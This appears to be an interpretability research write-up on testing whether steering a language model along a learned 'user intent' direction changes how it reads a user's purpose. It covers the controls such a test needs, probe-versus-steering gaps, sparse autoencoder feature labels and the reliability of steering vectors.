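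The model's help should change only as much as the purpose warrants. For example, steering the request about bleach and ammonia towards benign intent should leave the warning about toxic gas in place, since a well-meaning user needs it just as much.

Other kinds of direction should produce different patterns. The table applies when the model answers the two questions by letter, as in the patching experiments.

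| What v represents | Does the user want to upset someone? | Could a full answer cause harm? | Reply about the balloons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's purpose | More often yes | Little change | Explains, perhaps with a suggestion to ask first |
| A topic | Little change | Depends on the topic | Drifts to another subject |
| Harm in general | Little change | More often yes | Adds safety warnings |
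| Refusal | No consistent change | No consistent change | Declines |
| Unpleasant wording | More often yes | Perhaps more often yes | Sounds hostile or gloomy |
| Nothing in particular, but the push damages the model | Closer to guessing | Closer to guessing | Repeats itself or loses the thread |

A direction that represents unpleasant wording could also pass the test that asks about the user's purpose, so the experimenter should also steer the model on "My neighbour wants to surprise me" and ask what the user wants. A direction for the user's own purpose may change that answer, but it shouldn't make the neighbour seem unkind.

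*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan et al., NeurIPS 2024) reported that a model's picture of the user affects whether it refuses. Steering along a candidate intent direction could therefore change refusals by making the user seem like a worse person, without changing the apparent purpose of the request. Character and intent can differ, since a considerate person may want to annoy a neighbour who plays the drums at night. It is worth asking the model separately about the user's character and about what the user wants this time.

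### Controls

A steering experiment needs several comparisons, each with the same layer, tokens and vector length as the main test:

- random directions, which show what any push of that size does;
- directions from control edits, such as the average change from "please" to "delight", rescaled to the same length;
- a topic direction, such as the average difference between requests about balloons and requests about chilli sauce;
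- several strengths in both directions, plotted as a dose-response curve;
- the fluency of the replies at every strength;
- unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe;
- a prompt that states the purpose in words, with no steering.

Beating random directions is the easiest of these tests. Shafran and Geva found that a model's output responds mainly to a small set of directions, equivalent to about 1% of the dimensions of an activation. Difference-in-means directions for 50 concepts affected the output 90% more than random directions of the same length. A direction computed from almost any real difference between two groups of texts might therefore beat a random one. Directions for topics and control edits also come from real texts, so they are a fairer comparison.

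A useful dose-response curve rises steadily while the text remains fluent. If purpose scores change only at strengths that damage the text, the damage probably explains the change. Standard checks can miss that damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that a detector for very short replies and repeated words reported no broken text in some runs where the replies recycled whole phrases and vocabulary variety had fallen to about a third of normal. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives an example of a strongly steered reply that passed an automatic check although its meaning was distorted. A person should therefore read a sample of the replies at each strength.

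Testing on unrelated tasks can reveal damage that doesn't appear on the main task. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together in Qwen3 and asked for things like a tomato soup recipe. Some replies kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the activations by about the same amount. The random directions still did some damage, cutting vocabulary variety by about a third.

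### The closest published test

*They Infer What You Meant* reports the experiment closest to this one, using requests for recognition or criticism. The experimenter counted how often the replies offered feedback. Without steering, Qwen2.5 3B gave no feedback on 65% of the messages from people who wanted recognition. Steering raised this to 82%, and stronger steering raised it to 98%. Beyond that strength, the text became less coherent. Of the other five models, two also improved clearly and three already did well without steering.

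These results came from steering with a probe's weights at a late layer. Steering with the difference in means at the probe's best layer didn't work and tended to increase the unwanted feedback. Because the method and the layer changed together, the study can't show which of them mattered.

Steering along the learned direction had only a slightly larger effect than steering along the strongest of 48 random directions. On 24 messages, Qwen2.5 3B offered feedback 17 times when steered towards criticism and 3 times when steered towards recognition, a difference of 14. The largest difference from a random direction was 13. In Qwen2.5 7B, the learned direction produced a difference of 16, and the largest from a random direction was 15. The learned direction therefore ranked first of 49 in both models, which gives a p-value of 1/49, or about 0.02, for each.

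The direction also may not represent what the user wants. Steering towards recognition suppressed feedback even for users who had asked for blunt criticism. The share of these users who got feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper interprets this as the steered intent overriding the explicit request, but a direction that simply suppressed feedback would have the same effect.

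The paper reports a cosine of only 0.09 to 0.13 between the steering direction and a direction fitted to replies with and without feedback, which is evidence against that explanation. But even directions at right angles can influence each other in later layers, as earlier experiments on refusal showed. A more direct test would be to ask the steered model what the user wants.

Another experiment compared people who wanted sympathy for a problem with people who wanted it solved. A probe told them apart with 71% to 86% accuracy, but steering along random directions changed the replies at least as much as steering along the learned direction. The probe had found information about intent, but steering gave no evidence that the learned direction controls how the model responds to that intent.

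### When a probe works and steering doesn't

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good probe could help correct a model's mistakes. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 medical cases, of which 144 involved a hazard that called for action. The model flagged 65 of these. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

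They then averaged the activations for hazards the model flagged, subtracted the average for hazards it missed, and steered along the difference.

| Direction | Strength | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Flagged hazards lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged minus missed | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Flagged minus missed | 10 | 19 | 4 |

At the highest strength, steering corrected about a quarter of the missed hazards and did much less damage than good. Basu and colleagues did not run a random comparison at that strength. They also raised 20 sparse autoencoder features associated with hazards, which changed none of the model's decisions.

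The gap between what the model represents and what it does is probably smaller than Basu and colleagues suggest. They identified flagged hazards by searching the replies for keywords, and a better search raised the model's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%. The AUROC may also be inflated, because physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only a case's source would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The direction they steered along had a cosine of only 0.50 with the one that best separated hazardous from harmless cases, so the experiment didn't directly test the latter. It still shows that an excellent probe score doesn't guarantee useful steering.

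Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, used better controls but a weaker signal. Liu studied medical questions that a model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe identified these failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common label. None of the 29 ways of steering that Liu tried improved the answers. Steering along a known refusal direction had the expected effect, so a coding error is unlikely. Erasing the failure direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions made almost no difference. Liu concludes that the signal is entangled with the computation the model needs to answer at all.

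Shafran and Geva explain such failures by splitting the effect of a small push into three factors:

effect ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the output changes at all when the activation moves along v. Alignment is how far that change favours words that express the concept. Responsiveness depends on the total probability P that the model already gives to those words, and equals

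√(P(1 − P))

This is 0.5 when P is 50% but about 0.1 when P is 1%. With the other factors equal, a push has about five times as much effect when the model gives two purposes equal probability as when it gives one of them 99%. That is a good reason to steer ambiguous requests. In experiments with four models, low responsiveness cut the effect of steering by 95%, and low capacity cut it by 84%. With low alignment, steering towards a concept could make the model express it less.

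Shafran and Geva also trained probes restricted to high-capacity directions. These steered 17% to 118% better than ordinary probes, depending on the model, but their median detection accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. Ordinary probes apparently rely partly on information that has little influence on the output.

Decoding and steering results can also agree. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction for the output language reliably changed the language in which models replied, though removing it didn't completely erase the model's information about language. The best layers differed between models and language pairs, so a failure at one layer is weak evidence that a direction has no causal role.

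### What a feature's label leaves out

Sparse autoencoder features are usually labelled from the texts that activate them most. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether these labels predict what the features cause. One feature in Qwen3 was most active when the model disclaimed having thoughts or feelings, so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then steered along this feature while asking the model about its own nature.

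| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Raising the feature made disclaimers rarer, although they should have stayed common if the feature simply caused them. The model also began to write like a contemplative philosopher. But at a strength of 500, only 12 of the 96 replies were free of repeated phrases and had a normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering.

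Lowering a feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. The share of replies with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, as the feature's label would suggest, and the text stayed fluent. The share written in the first person plural also rose from 5.6% to 100%, so the label was correct but incomplete. Similarly, amplifying a feature that is active when users state bad intentions might cause moralising or villainous prose.

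Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which features used by a truth probe also affect the model's answers. They ranked features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive Gemma 2 9B's true-or-false answers were to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random features.

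The 27% figure is the most favourable. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only ones 8.5%. Some difference between the two sets was likely from the start, because they chose the shared features partly for their estimated influence on the answers. Both sets still changed far more answers than random features did, so the probe had found at least some of what the model uses.

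### Taking a steering vector apart

A steering vector can have mixed effects because it combines several concepts. Hiramatsu and colleagues, in September 2026, described a way to separate them:

1. Collect activations from two groups of texts, and match each activation in the first group with the most similar one in the second.
2. Subtract the members of each match, which gives thousands of small steering vectors.
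3. Train a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features to rebuild each vector from about four of them.
4. Steer along each feature separately, and have a language model describe how the replies change.
5. Discard features whose descriptions don't match their effects, that have nothing to do with the first group, or that repeat another feature.

They applied this to the difference between medical texts and ordinary instructions. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the overall difference in means had scattered effects, but the separate features had recognisable effects, introducing terms related to cell biology, treatments, research findings and diseases.

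Hiramatsu and colleagues measured consistency by comparing the descriptions of a vector's effect across 128 instructions. For medical texts, average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the overall vectors and 0.33 to 0.46 for the separate features. In a second dataset, of safe and unsafe replies, one overall vector was more consistent than its features on average, because it mostly concerned cyberattacks. Overall vectors from that dataset also had components that opposed one another.

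Some of the improvement comes from the last step, which keeps only features with clear effects. Even so, the method suits a candidate intent direction. The matched pairs already provide the matches needed for the first step, although a few hundred may again be too few. If the components are secrecy, spouses and requests for instructions, the direction mixes intent with topic and action.

### Reliability

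Average effects can hide failures on individual requests. If steering raises the purpose score by 2 on 80 requests and lowers it by 3 on 20, the average still rises by 1. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reviews earlier work in which steering helped on average but had no effect or the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs, and didn't work at all for some behaviours.

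Braun tested Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions to look for ways to predict this. Steering was more reliable when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the resulting vector. Both are easy to check on matched pairs before steering. If the difference for balloons points one way and the difference for chilli sauce another, their average is unlikely to steer either request well. The experimenter should also report the share of requests that moved the wrong way.

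Braun also computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. If later layers don't respond to some direction n, then v and v + n have the same effect on the output, at least for small pushes. Infinitely many vectors are equivalent in this way, so no test of the output can single one out.

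Their experiments support this less strongly than the proof does. They compared vectors from two methods for five traits, such as politeness and sentiment. The cosine similarity between the two vectors for a trait ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with either one produced replies that scored about the same on that trait. Two vectors will also produce similar replies if neither has much effect, so the comparison is informative only where steering clearly beats no steering.

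A successful steering experiment can show that pushing along v changes the purpose a model attributes to the user, but not that v is the direction the model normally uses. Patching along v is a stronger test of this because it moves the activation only as far as real requests differ. If a push that small still changes the attributed purpose, the model plausibly relies on at least part of v.
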